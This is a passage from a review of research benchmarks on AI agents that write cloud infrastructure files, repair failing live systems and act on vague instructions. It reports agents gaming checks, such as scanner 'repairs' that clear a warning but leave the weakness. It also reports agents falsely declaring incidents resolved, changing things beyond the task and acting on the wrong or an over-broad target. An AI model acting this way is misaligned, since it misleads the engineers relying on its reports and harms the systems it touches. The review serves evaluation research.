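Nekrasov and colleagues also classified the errors by the check at which the file fails and by the underlying mistake. Their taxonomy has 15 patterns, including false facts, missing parts and failures to account for context. The errors in the DPIaC-Eval tests fit this scheme fairly well. The second most common error, a setting that AWS doesn't have, is a false fact. A parameter with no value is a missing part, although the model may have left the value out because it wrote the file as if the user already had the network in question.

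Much production work consists of edits to existing files. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such edits with 100 tasks from 34 codebases. The projects use AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in a general-purpose programming language such as Python and converts the description into a CloudFormation template. For each task, the researchers removed a block of code, told the model what the missing code should do, and ran tests on the resulting template without deploying it. The tests check, for example, that a resource exists and has the right permissions.

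Twenty models each had one attempt at each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 34%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%, DeepSeek R1 with 24% and OpenAI's o3 with 23%. The ranking may favour Anthropic, because Claude models typically drafted the tasks and received a differently formatted prompt. Over five runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41% of the tasks at least once but averaged 28.8%, so an agent can get the same request right in one run and wrong in another.

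Most failures were syntax errors, such as settings used incorrectly. Logical errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, made up 5% to 30% of errors depending on the model. Ordinary automated checks would stop most syntax errors, so reviewers would mainly see the logical ones.

A second attempt helped a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 44% with basic error messages and a count of passed tests, and to 64% with the full test output. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the full output often contains the values that the tests expect, so a model could copy the answer without understanding its mistake. An agent in production doesn't get these expected values. AWS returns an error for a setting that doesn't exist, but it accepts a valid permission that is broader than the user intended.

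### Security warnings depend on the scanner

Vargas and colleagues asked seven models for Terraform files in 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. Three were commercial: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model the paper calls Claude Opus 4, although the researchers used the identifier for Claude Opus 4.5. The other four were smaller open models. Prompts contained either no security instructions, general ones, or the exact scanner rules the file had to satisfy. Each model produced 510 files, and the researchers scanned the valid ones with Checkov and Trivy.

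Without security instructions, no file from the commercial models passed every Checkov rule, and only a few passed Trivy. In the table below, the first two columns give shares of all 510 files. The last two cover only valid files that the model wrote when its prompt included the detailed list of rules.

| Model | Valid file | Produced a plan | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
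| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.2% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% | 79.2% | 1.9% |

The model that was best at writing valid files was the worst of the three on security. WizardCoder 33B, one of the open models, is a more extreme case, with 77.8% of its files valid but none passing Checkov. A team therefore can't assume that a valid file is secure.

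The two scanners disagree so much that calling a file "secure" means little without naming the scanner. Trivy passed more than nine in ten of Claude Opus 4.5's files, while Checkov failed more than three quarters of them, partly because the researchers had Trivy ignore minor problems. With the detailed prompts, the two most common Checkov failures were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region. A company may want both features, but leaving them out doesn't give an attacker access.

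This also affects the DPIaC-Eval results. On average, the models' final files satisfied 75.3% of the individual Checkov rules, but only 8.4% of the files satisfied every rule that applied to them. The other 91.6% failed at least one rule, but this doesn't show that they are dangerous.

Models can often remove scanner warnings when given them. Vargas and colleagues returned the scanners' output to each model once, and 61.4% of GPT-5.4's valid revisions then passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of its original files. Removing a warning only helps if the model also fixed the weakness that caused it.

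### Repairs that clear a warning

Alsaid and colleagues built TerraProbe to check whether such repairs are real. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet Terraform files with a Checkov warning to fix, and evaluated 96 repairs from each model, 288 in all. Of each model's repairs, 28 were to files in which the researchers had planted a fault and 68 were to files from public projects. The prompt included the rule's name but not its purpose.

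TerraProbe runs five layers of checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the primary model, and its 96 repairs fared as follows:

1. The targeted warning disappeared in 80 repairs (83.3%).
2. The whole file passed all of Checkov's rules in 10 (10.4%).
3. Terraform's validation command accepted 87 (90.6%).
4. Terraform produced a plan for 38 (39.6%).
5. The researchers could compare the new plan with the one from before the repair for 37 (38.5%).

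The two sharp drops are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. The prompt told the model to fix one warning and leave unrelated parts alone, so a file with other warnings would still fail the full scan. Most of the failures to produce a plan came from the public projects. Terraform couldn't plan many of these even before the repair because the test environment lacked components they depend on. Only 14 of the 68 repairs to public projects reached plan comparison, compared with 23 of the 28 repairs to planted faults.

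People then judged the 37 repairs that had reached the last layer. All 23 repairs to planted faults were sound. Of the 14 from public projects, three were sound, one hadn't removed the warning, and ten (71.4%) had removed the warning but left the weakness in place. Of the other two models, GPT-4o made nine such repairs out of 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made eight.

One of the ten was an access-policy repair of the kind mentioned earlier. The original policy allowed every action on every storage bucket. In simplified notation, with an invented bucket name, the policy began like this:

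```
Allow   s3:*           on   *
```

Checkov flagged the asterisk at the end, which stands for all resources. The model split the rule in two:

```
Allow   s3:GetObject   on   example-logs/*
Allow   s3:*           on   *
```

The first line now names a specific bucket, and Alsaid and colleagues report that the warning disappeared. But AWS combines the permissions granted by each line of a policy, so the second line still grants everything the original did.

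The mechanism is plausible, but 71.4% is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens. It is based on only 14 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. Those cases also seem to have been unusual. The researchers supplied missing components so that another 31 public-project repairs could reach plan comparison. Of these, 28 were sound, three hadn't removed the warning, and none had removed the warning while leaving the weakness. Across both groups, the share is ten in 45, or 22%.

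A more basic problem concerns CKV2_AWS_11, the rule involved in nine of the ten cases. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a check for unlimited permissions, but Checkov's own index and Vargas and colleagues both describe it as a check that a network keeps logs of its traffic. Alsaid and colleagues' account is also inconsistent. They say that the rule looks for a lone asterisk as the resource and that the repairs got past it, but they also report that a short script that looks for a lone asterisk catches all nine. They may have mislabelled the rule, but until somebody reruns the cases, TerraProbe is better evidence that a repair can pass the checks without fixing the fault than of how often this happens. Its models are also old, and two date from 2024.

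### Comparison with files that people write

A high error rate in agent-written files matters less if files written by engineers are no better. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the same three scanners on 1,196 generated files and 634 written by people. The generated files came from 100 tasks and nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The human-written files came from three public collections.

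Files that declare more resources tend to have fewer security findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Among these, each model's files had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, in files with a single resource. In files with twenty or more, it was 1.4, which could be due to chance. Shaw argues that this pattern is a problem because reviewers are likely to skim small files and read large ones carefully.

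Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. A warning on one of those tasks shows that the model followed instructions. These tasks don't explain the whole gap, because every model's rate is still at least 2.4 times the human rate when they are excluded.

A more serious problem is that the program that counts resources evidently misses many of those in generated CloudFormation templates. It finds fewer than one per template on average, compared with 23 per generated Terraform file. The undercount inflates the findings per resource and may cause large templates to be classed as small, the group where the measured gap is greatest. Counts are most reliable for Terraform, where generated files had 4.60 findings per resource and human-written files had 2.75. This comparison doesn't adjust for size, and because the generated files were about ten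 times as large, it probably understates the gap. Agent-written files do seem to draw more warnings than human-written ones, but "three and a half times" is more precise than the evidence allows. The human-written files also include reference examples, which engineers may have prepared more carefully than everyday company configuration.

The generated files were also larger, averaging 13 to 36 resources depending on the model, compared with 5.31 in the human files. Shaw concludes that models build more than engineers would, but this doesn't follow because the people weren't doing the same tasks. Generated files had about three resources for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones, so the average depends heavily on how many complex tasks the benchmark contains. Researchers would have to give engineers the same requests to find out whether agents overbuild. If agents do overbuild, reviewers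 will have longer plans to read.

Shaw's study and the one by Vargas and colleagues tested the newest models in this research, but companies have since released stronger ones. The results are mixed on whether newer models write better files. On simple tasks, the median number of findings per resource fell from 6.88 for GPT-4o to 3.25 for GPT-5. But 27% to 35% of each leading model's files were valid on the first attempt, and GPT-4o was already in that range. Many of the tasks were large, and the models had no chance to correct their errors. Current agents can run the checks themselves and try again, so they probably deliver far fewer broken files than these figures suggest. It is less clear that they deliver fewer files that work but grant too much access, because a successful deployment gives an agent no reason to look for that mistake.

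A panel of engineers might not agree on which files are secure either. Shaw had three cloud security practitioners score a sample of the tasks on criteria including whether each one posed a meaningful security decision. Their agreement on that question was 0.059, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.391, on whether a task was realistic. This measure can also be low when raters give nearly every item the same score, so the three may have disagreed less often than 0.059 suggests. They were also judging task descriptions, not checking finished files for faults. Even so, if experienced practitioners can't agree on which requests involve a security decision, a company that sends only "security-relevant" changes to a specialist will get different results depending on who sorts them.

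## How reliable agents are at repairing live systems

A bad repair during an outage changes a system that people are already struggling to use, whereas a bad configuration file in an empty test account wastes only a few minutes. Since 2025, researchers have built several tests of how well agents repair systems during outages, and the best results range from 2.4% of faults repaired in one test to 78.5% in another. Much of that range comes from differences in what each test counts as a repair and how long the agent has to make it.

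### Breaking a system on purpose

In most of these tests, researchers start an application on Kubernetes, often a demonstration online shop made of a dozen or more small services, and run a program that imitates its customers. Then they inject a fault, such as a wrong port number, too low a memory limit or a missing database permission. The agent reads metrics and logs, inspects the pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and issues commands. When the agent signals that it has finished, or its time runs out, a program checks the system.

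Researchers who inject a fault know its cause and at least one repair that works, whereas engineers sometimes never agree on the cause of a real incident. But these tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to inject. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that injected faults differ from incidents that develop gradually, overlap or start outside the company.

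ITBench (2025) was an early test of agents repairing live systems. It has 94 scenarios, and the first agents solved only 13.8% of the tasks about keeping services running, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). Those models are long out of date, and the scoring was lenient. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that a script that just keeps restarting pods can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because the alert clears while the fault remains. A later offshoot, ITBench-AA, tests only diagnosis, using recorded incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 47%, according to Hugging Face.

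Clark and colleagues' replacement, SREGym, has 90 problems on live systems. The agent submits a written diagnosis, repairs the system and then reports that it is done. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist of nine questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The researchers tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Stratus, an agent built for operations work, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the cheaper Kimi K2.5.

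Claude Code had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had the best repair rate, 78.5%. No agent both diagnosed and repaired more than 60.7% of the problems. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's lead in repairs to a mechanism that undoes a failed attempt and tries again.

Agents often repaired failures that they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent, 22% to 62% of the attempts that began with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a working repair. Sometimes the agent recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, such as a restart. In other cases it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Trial and error does no harm on a test system, but Hochstein worries about it in production, where each failed attempt is another change to a system that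 is already failing.

The harder problems also give some support to Hochstein's forecast. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, every agent's diagnosis rate fell, and Stratus's repair rate dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%. Thirteen problems involve kinds of failure that older tests lack, such as hardware faults and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger is gone. With the two stronger models, agents diagnosed and repaired 58% to 64% of the problems from older tests but only 15% to 28% of these thirteen. In one of them, a disk returned intermittent read errors, but Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed examining the disk. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a team that judged its agent on familiar faults would have badly overestimated its performance on these.

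### Repairs that have to last

A service can look healthy for a minute after a repair and fail again at the next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that catches this. Of the seven live-system tests the paper compares, only its own and the 12-task test in *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) check a repair again after a wait or a restart.

Incident-Arena has 20 tasks, all written by people, on three applications: the shop software Saleor, the business-management system ERPNext and an imitation of the messaging service Slack. The agent has up to an hour and narrow permissions. Its repair then has to pass two checks:

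- The outcome check runs for three minutes after the agent stops, while simulated users keep sending requests. Response times, error rates and the share of successful requests must stay within limits measured on the healthy system.
- For the safety check, a program restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, then confirms that the repair is still in place. It also confirms that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

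The researchers ran ten models three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in all. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort, had a reported pass rate of 64.3%. That may be slightly too high, because the paper's grid of individual results shows 36 passes in 60 trials, or 60%. A rate of 64.3% would match 36 passes in 56 trials.

The next table shows each model's results averaged over all effort levels. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how often a model would pass the same task three times in a row.

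| Model | Trials passed | Three passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (lowest of the ten) | 25.6% | 9.0% |

With only 20 tasks, these averages are imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's 95% interval runs from 43% to 74%. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 attempts at a task in which messages become very slow and then storage slows too, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. On a task where messages fail during a compliance window, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and Opus 5.5 passed three. The overall ranking is of little use to a company whose outages resemble one of these tasks.

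About 71% of the trials passed the outcome check, but only 38% also passed the second check. So nearly half of the repairs that left the service looking healthy had some other defect. For example, the repair wouldn't survive a restart, or the agent had changed something outside the task. The 71% is approximate because the paper reports in its text that 340 trials failed only the outcome check, but its table of verdicts lists 246.

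### Declaring success too early

Agents in Incident-Arena usually found the right place to start, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the researchers' reference solution, but only 59% of these trials passed.

In 340 of the 672 failures among them, the service was still outside its limits after the agent had declared the job done. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was in progress, but more often the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Another 329 failed the safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after it had fixed the problem. In 145 trials, for instance, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

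The pattern is stronger in the twelve tasks that have more than one fault. Agents carried out part of the reference solution in 595 trials of these tasks, and only 15 of those trials passed. In 549 of the 595, the agent declared the repair complete, so it would not have paged anyone if it had been on call under Tane's proposal.

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is knowing when to stop. Among trials with the full fix, 71.7% passed if the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, and only 18.6% passed if it took ten minutes or more. This doesn't show that finishing faster would help, because agents have a reason to finish when the service looks healthy and to carry on when errors linger. The slow trials therefore probably include more repairs that were already going badly. Making further changes after the full fix is a more plausible problem.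 Agents that then left the system alone passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made more changes, although the same selection effect could explain part of that gap.

More thinking did not help much. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

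One explanation, from *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026), is that operations has no equivalent of the test suite a coding agent can run to see whether its change worked. More reasoning doesn't supply one, so the agent has to choose its own checks, decide how long to watch and guess what else the fault may have damaged.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rigged version of one ERPNext task. A fault stops the application from writing to its database. The agent finds and corrects the bad setting, successfully writes a test record, and reports that it has resolved the incident. But an outside process that the agent can't reach puts the fault back about once a second, and the test record happened to be written just before the fault returned. Customers still can't save anything, and the outcome check fails.

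The researchers ran the rigged version 17 times with one model. In 11 runs the agent falsely reported success after a test write of this kind, and in the other six it correctly reported that the fault remained. On the normal task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The rigged version doesn't measure repair skill, because no lasting repair was possible. But real systems undo repairs too. If an agent changes a live setting and leaves the old value in the Terraform file, Terraform will restore the old value the next time somebody applies the file. In the experiment, a second test write a minute later would have shown that the repair hadn't lasted, but in the Terraform case the agent would have to check the file.

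Approving an agent's commands in advance offers little protection against partial repairs, because each command is correct. The mistakes are in the steps the agent leaves out and in its final report. If the agent closes the incident based on that report, engineers may stop investigating while the service is still failing.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Real outages seldom happen one at a time or come with a description of the problem. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of a running application and injected about 60 faults over an hour, followed by 30 minutes with no new ones. On average, about six faults were active at once. Some faults were code changes that had passed their tests and gone through the normal release process. The mix of fault types follows a study of incidents at a large cloud provider. The agent got no notice of faults and had to work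 out from a stream of alerts how many problems there were.

Each fault is worth up to one point:

(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it named the responsible service and component, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100. One attempt at a forbidden operation halves the score. An agent could therefore score 66.7 without repairing anything.

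The best of the ten methods scored 41.3. It combines Keep, an open-source program that groups alerts by fixed rules, with one model call per turn for diagnosis and a repair plan. A runbook that uses no language model came second with 33.5. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out the listed action, such as rolling back a service when errors rise or adding copies when none are available. Codex scored 8.1 or 20.4, depending on the model, and Claude Code scored 13.4 or 14.3.

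Repairs hardly contributed to any of these scores. The runbook repaired 2.4% of the faults, the highest share in the main comparison, and several methods repaired none. Apart from two methods that took almost no action, more than half of each method's actions were on a service with a live fault, but they rarely fixed it. With Kimi K2.5, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired.

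These are poor results, but the conditions were severe. Tian and colleagues woke the agent every 120 seconds and stopped it 110 seconds later. They removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if it took effect before then. They also chose inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 per run. They acknowledge that neither model is the most capable available and that they designed the schedule as a stress test.

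Two runs with the same kind of fault show how much timing matters. In both, a service referenced a bad software image and needed a rollback. The Keep-based agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault appeared. The service took up to five more minutes to recover, and the researchers removed the fault two minutes after that. Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a third that the test's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back at minute 52, two minutes before the researchers removed the fault. If the service needed as long to recover as in the other run, the rollback would have worked too late to count. An engineer watching a real outage would probably have called this a slow repair.

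Agents did much better in shorter runs with fewer faults. In these runs, where faults stayed until the end, the simple reasoning agent repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

Tian and colleagues also measured whether users were better off with the agent than with nobody acting. One method using Kimi K2.5 left users 50% worse off by this measure. But OpsMem, using the same model, left them 24% worse off even though it took only five actions in three runs. Five actions are unlikely to have done that much damage, so the measure is probably too noisy to show whether agents made these outages worse.

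### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the step between diagnosis and repair. Its test, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration shop. For each incident, a model receives the logs, metrics and system state. It then names the faulty service and the type of fault, and chooses an action and its target. It gets one answer and can't try anything on the system first.

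Five models, given material retrieved for each incident, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, but their repair plans were valid in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the fault type, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid. About two thirds of the invalid plans used the wrong operation. In a typical case, the shopping-cart service can't look up the network address of another service it needs. The model correctly names the cart service and restarts it, but the restarted service fails at the same lookup.

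Part of this gap comes from how R2Act scores plans. None of the five models produced a valid plan for either type of address-lookup fault, which together make up 96 of the 302 incidents. According to Qi and colleagues, plans for these faults often left out a required field, the dependency to repair, which an engineer could sometimes fill in. Without these incidents, the best model's plans were valid about 88% of the time and the worst model's about 54%, so the gap shrinks a great deal for the best model but remains for the others.

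Qi and colleagues also carried out one model's plans on a live system, and all 146 valid plans restored the service. But they counted a repair as successful only if R2Act had already marked the plan valid, so the result wouldn't show whether a plan marked invalid also restored the service. Clark and colleagues object to faults made with the kind of tool that R2Act uses, which disrupts a network or overloads a processor from outside. They argue that the only true repair is to switch the tool off.

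Agents in SREGym often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. The main difference from R2Act is that SREGym's agents could see the results of their actions and try again. R2Act is closer to an approval request, because the model's first proposal has to be right. Many of the bad actions in R2Act followed a correct diagnosis, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would let them through.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often misdiagnosed faults in databases under realistic load. The test has 106 scenarios on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Agents have to search thousands of measurements and business logs for the cause, then restore the database without breaking safety rules. In 848 automated runs, agents diagnosed 32.7% of the faults, achieved the required recovery in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of the successful recoveries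 broke a safety rule.

DBA-Bench is unusual in including people. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios (roughly 99), while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9% (roughly 19). The size of the gap depends on how many administrators took part and how long they had, but it is too large to dismiss. It supports having a person do database repairs, but is weaker support for having a person approve an agent's repairs, because these administrators investigated the fault themselves and a reviewer usually sees only the agent's account of it.

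*DiagDBench* (2026), which tests agents on 454 cases annotated by experts, reports persistent limitations across several database agents.

### Why the results differ

The best results look less contradictory beside what each test asked for.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | Remove a failure within 30 minutes, with retries | 78.5% |
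| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | Restore the service so that it survives a restart, and change nothing else | 64.3% |
| R2Act, by Qi and colleagues | Choose one valid action, with no retries | 60.3% |
| DBA-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | Repair a busy database within safety rules | 17.9% |
| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | Repair about sixty overlapping faults in turns of under two minutes | 2.4% |

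The models tested also differ, so the scores in the table don't reflect difficulty alone. Incident-Arena tested much newer models than SREGym and still got a lower best score, which suggests that its stricter checks lower scores a lot. SRE-Marathon combined the hardest conditions with cheap models, and nobody has tested how much a leading model with more time would improve on its 2.4% score.

SREGym is the closest match for a company that wants an agent to handle single, familiar faults. The best agents tested on it repaired about three quarters of the problems, and retries are reasonable if the team can undo each attempt. Incident-Arena is a better guide to whether an agent should be allowed to close an incident by itself, and for now it should not. For large outages with many alerts, SRE-Marathon's results support using fixed rules for grouping alerts and for the standard first responses,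 and a model for diagnosis. DBA-Bench's results are a strong reason to leave database repairs to people.

None of these percentages can be used directly as *p*, the share of an agent's changes that are wrong, in the earlier calculation of when approval is worthwhile. An attempt can contain dozens of changes, and many failed attempts leave the service no worse than before. Those failures only waste time, but they waste much more of it if the agent falsely reports success and everyone stops watching. The tests rarely measure how much new damage a failed repair does, which a company needs to know before it removes the approval step.

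The tests may also overstate what agents can do at a real company, because they give the agent working tools. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reports that limited access to production held agents back more than reasoning did. In one investigation, the agent's practice copy ran an older version than production and never reproduced the fault, because transactions blocked one another only under production's load. Every scenario in Incident-Arena and DBA-Bench also contains a real fault, whereas on-call engineers get many alerts that need no action. These two tests therefore don't measure how often an agent would try to repair a healthy system.

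All of these scores will soon be out of date. In Incident-Arena, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 35.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 54.0%, a gain about four times the average from raising reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are the strongest models in these five tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models, which would probably score higher on repairs. It is harder to guess whether the newer models are also better at noticing that a repair is unfinished, since Opus 5.5 declared success too early in 32% of its failures, compared with 25% for Opus 5.

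## When agents change the wrong thing or more than was asked

An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for example by restarting the right service in the wrong environment or deleting a whole directory to remove one file. Some of the failed repairs in Incident-Arena were of this kind, and a score that counts only finished tasks would not reflect them.

The user's wording is often part of the cause. An agent told to "delete the old release" has to ask, guess or stop if it finds three old releases, though the same request would be clear to a colleague who knows which one is meant. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves open which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how broad or destructive the operation may be.

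### An experiment with vague instructions

In July 2026 Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench, a test of what agents do with such instructions. It has 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code, rolling back a staging release or raising a temporary processor quota. The researchers modelled each family on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool, and gave it a single correct action. They then varied three things in the instruction:

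- Clarity of intent has four levels. The clearest instruction states the action in full, while the vaguer ones drop context and add hints that the system is in production use.
- Certainty of target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The operation is either on something contained, or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

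That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, and 2,208 prompts in all. The researchers wrote the clearest version by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping words in and out. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32, so any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the wording.

One of the 69 tasks is to silence a known alert in a development environment. The wording below is invented but follows the same scheme.

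| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the clear version) | Silence the alert `worker-memory-high` for `report-worker` in the development cluster for two hours. |
| Vaguer target | Silence the memory alert for two hours. |
| Vaguest target | Silence that old alert for two hours. |
| Vaguest target and vague intent | That old alert keeps going off and customers are online. Can you sort it out? |
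| Larger blast radius only | Silence `worker-memory-high` for `report-worker` for two hours in the alerting system that production also uses. |

Suppose a user asks an agent to silence "that old alert" while three alerts are firing. The agent might silence the one that has been firing longest. If that alert belongs to the payments service and the user meant one from `report-worker`, the agent has chosen the wrong target. It might instead mute everything from `report-worker`, which silences the right alert but also hides a warning that the disk is nearly full. Ji and colleagues call this error over-scope. The agent could also ask which alert the user means.

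A program compares the state of the system before and after each run. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. A run is an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong target, acted too broadly, or both. The two errors often overlap, because changing an object that belongs to another team can count as both.

### Guessing instead of asking

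The researchers tested three models in three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The agents ran without approval requests. The last column of the table is the number of oversteps divided by the number of runs in which the agent acted.

| Agent and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
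| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |

These figures confirm the body of the paper, which reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract wrongly gives that range as the share of all runs, which was 27.0% to 46.3%.

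Most of the prompts are deliberately vague, and only 138 of the 2,208 state both the action and the target in full, so neither range is a forecast for ordinary work. Teams whose engineers write precise requests should see fewer oversteps, while those that often write requests like "clean this up" might see more.

How precisely the instruction named the target made by far the biggest difference. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Between those two extremes, the share with a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and the share with an over-broad action rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Ji and colleagues report that, in the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from their surroundings and went ahead without confirming it.

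Agents acted less often when the target was vaguer, in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target compared with 70.9% with an exact one. For the vaguest target, that works out to about 5% of all runs ending in the correct action and about 54% in an overstep. DeepSeek-v4 has the most influence on these pooled figures because it contributed the most scored runs, and it acted in 83.0% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more cautious and acted in fewer than two in five runs with the vaguest target.

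Vague intent did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4% of runs with an action. The harm was probably smaller because an agent that knows exactly which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Naming the target is therefore the easiest precaution a user can take, but it isn't enough on its own. When the instruction named the target exactly, nearly a third of actions were still too broad, though some of those instructions were vague about the action.

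Agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%), and the share of correct actions also barely changed. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to missing information but not to how much damage a command could do.

That conclusion may be a bit too strong. Only the wording changes, so an agent that reads "production" and then inspects the system finds the same files as before, and could reasonably take that as a sign of lower risk. The vaguer levels of intent also contain hints about production, so some of the prompts meant to sound contained sound risky too. Claude Code, at least, reacted slightly, asking a question in 42.0% of runs with the smaller blast radius and 47.1% with the larger. Still, these results give very little support for expecting an agent to slow down by itself near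 production.

How often agents asked a question depended on the model and the program running it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which OpenCode lacks. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5% of runs.

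Agents asked more questions as the target got vaguer, but not consistently more as the intent did. In Claude Code, the share of runs with questions rose to 63.1% at the third level of vague intent, then fell to 49.6% at the fourth. An agent that sees four candidate branches can ask which one the user means, but a request like "Can you sort it out?" leaves it with no obvious question, so it is more likely to guess or give up.

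### Where a small edit reaches many services

Shared control planes, such as traffic routing, quotas, alerting and rollout settings, let one edit affect many services. Ji and colleagues sorted their tasks into nine groups by what the agent has to change. In the seven groups where the task changes a single object, such as a branch or a package, agents took over-broad actions in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. In the two groups that go through shared control planes, the rates were 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

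In the infrastructure group, another 12.6% of runs were safe successes. No run can be both, so agents acted in at least 89.8% of these runs, compared with about 65% across the whole test. Agents showed the least restraint on infrastructure tasks, where a mistake spreads most easily.

The explanation is plausible, since deleting the wrong branch affects one branch, while a slightly too general routing rule redirects everyone's traffic. But the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place and says there are three in another. The researchers also used real tools where they could, including the version-control program git, but imitated heavier ones such as kubectl, so the comparison is partly between real and imitation tools. For some tasks, people could disagree about how narrow an action had to be.

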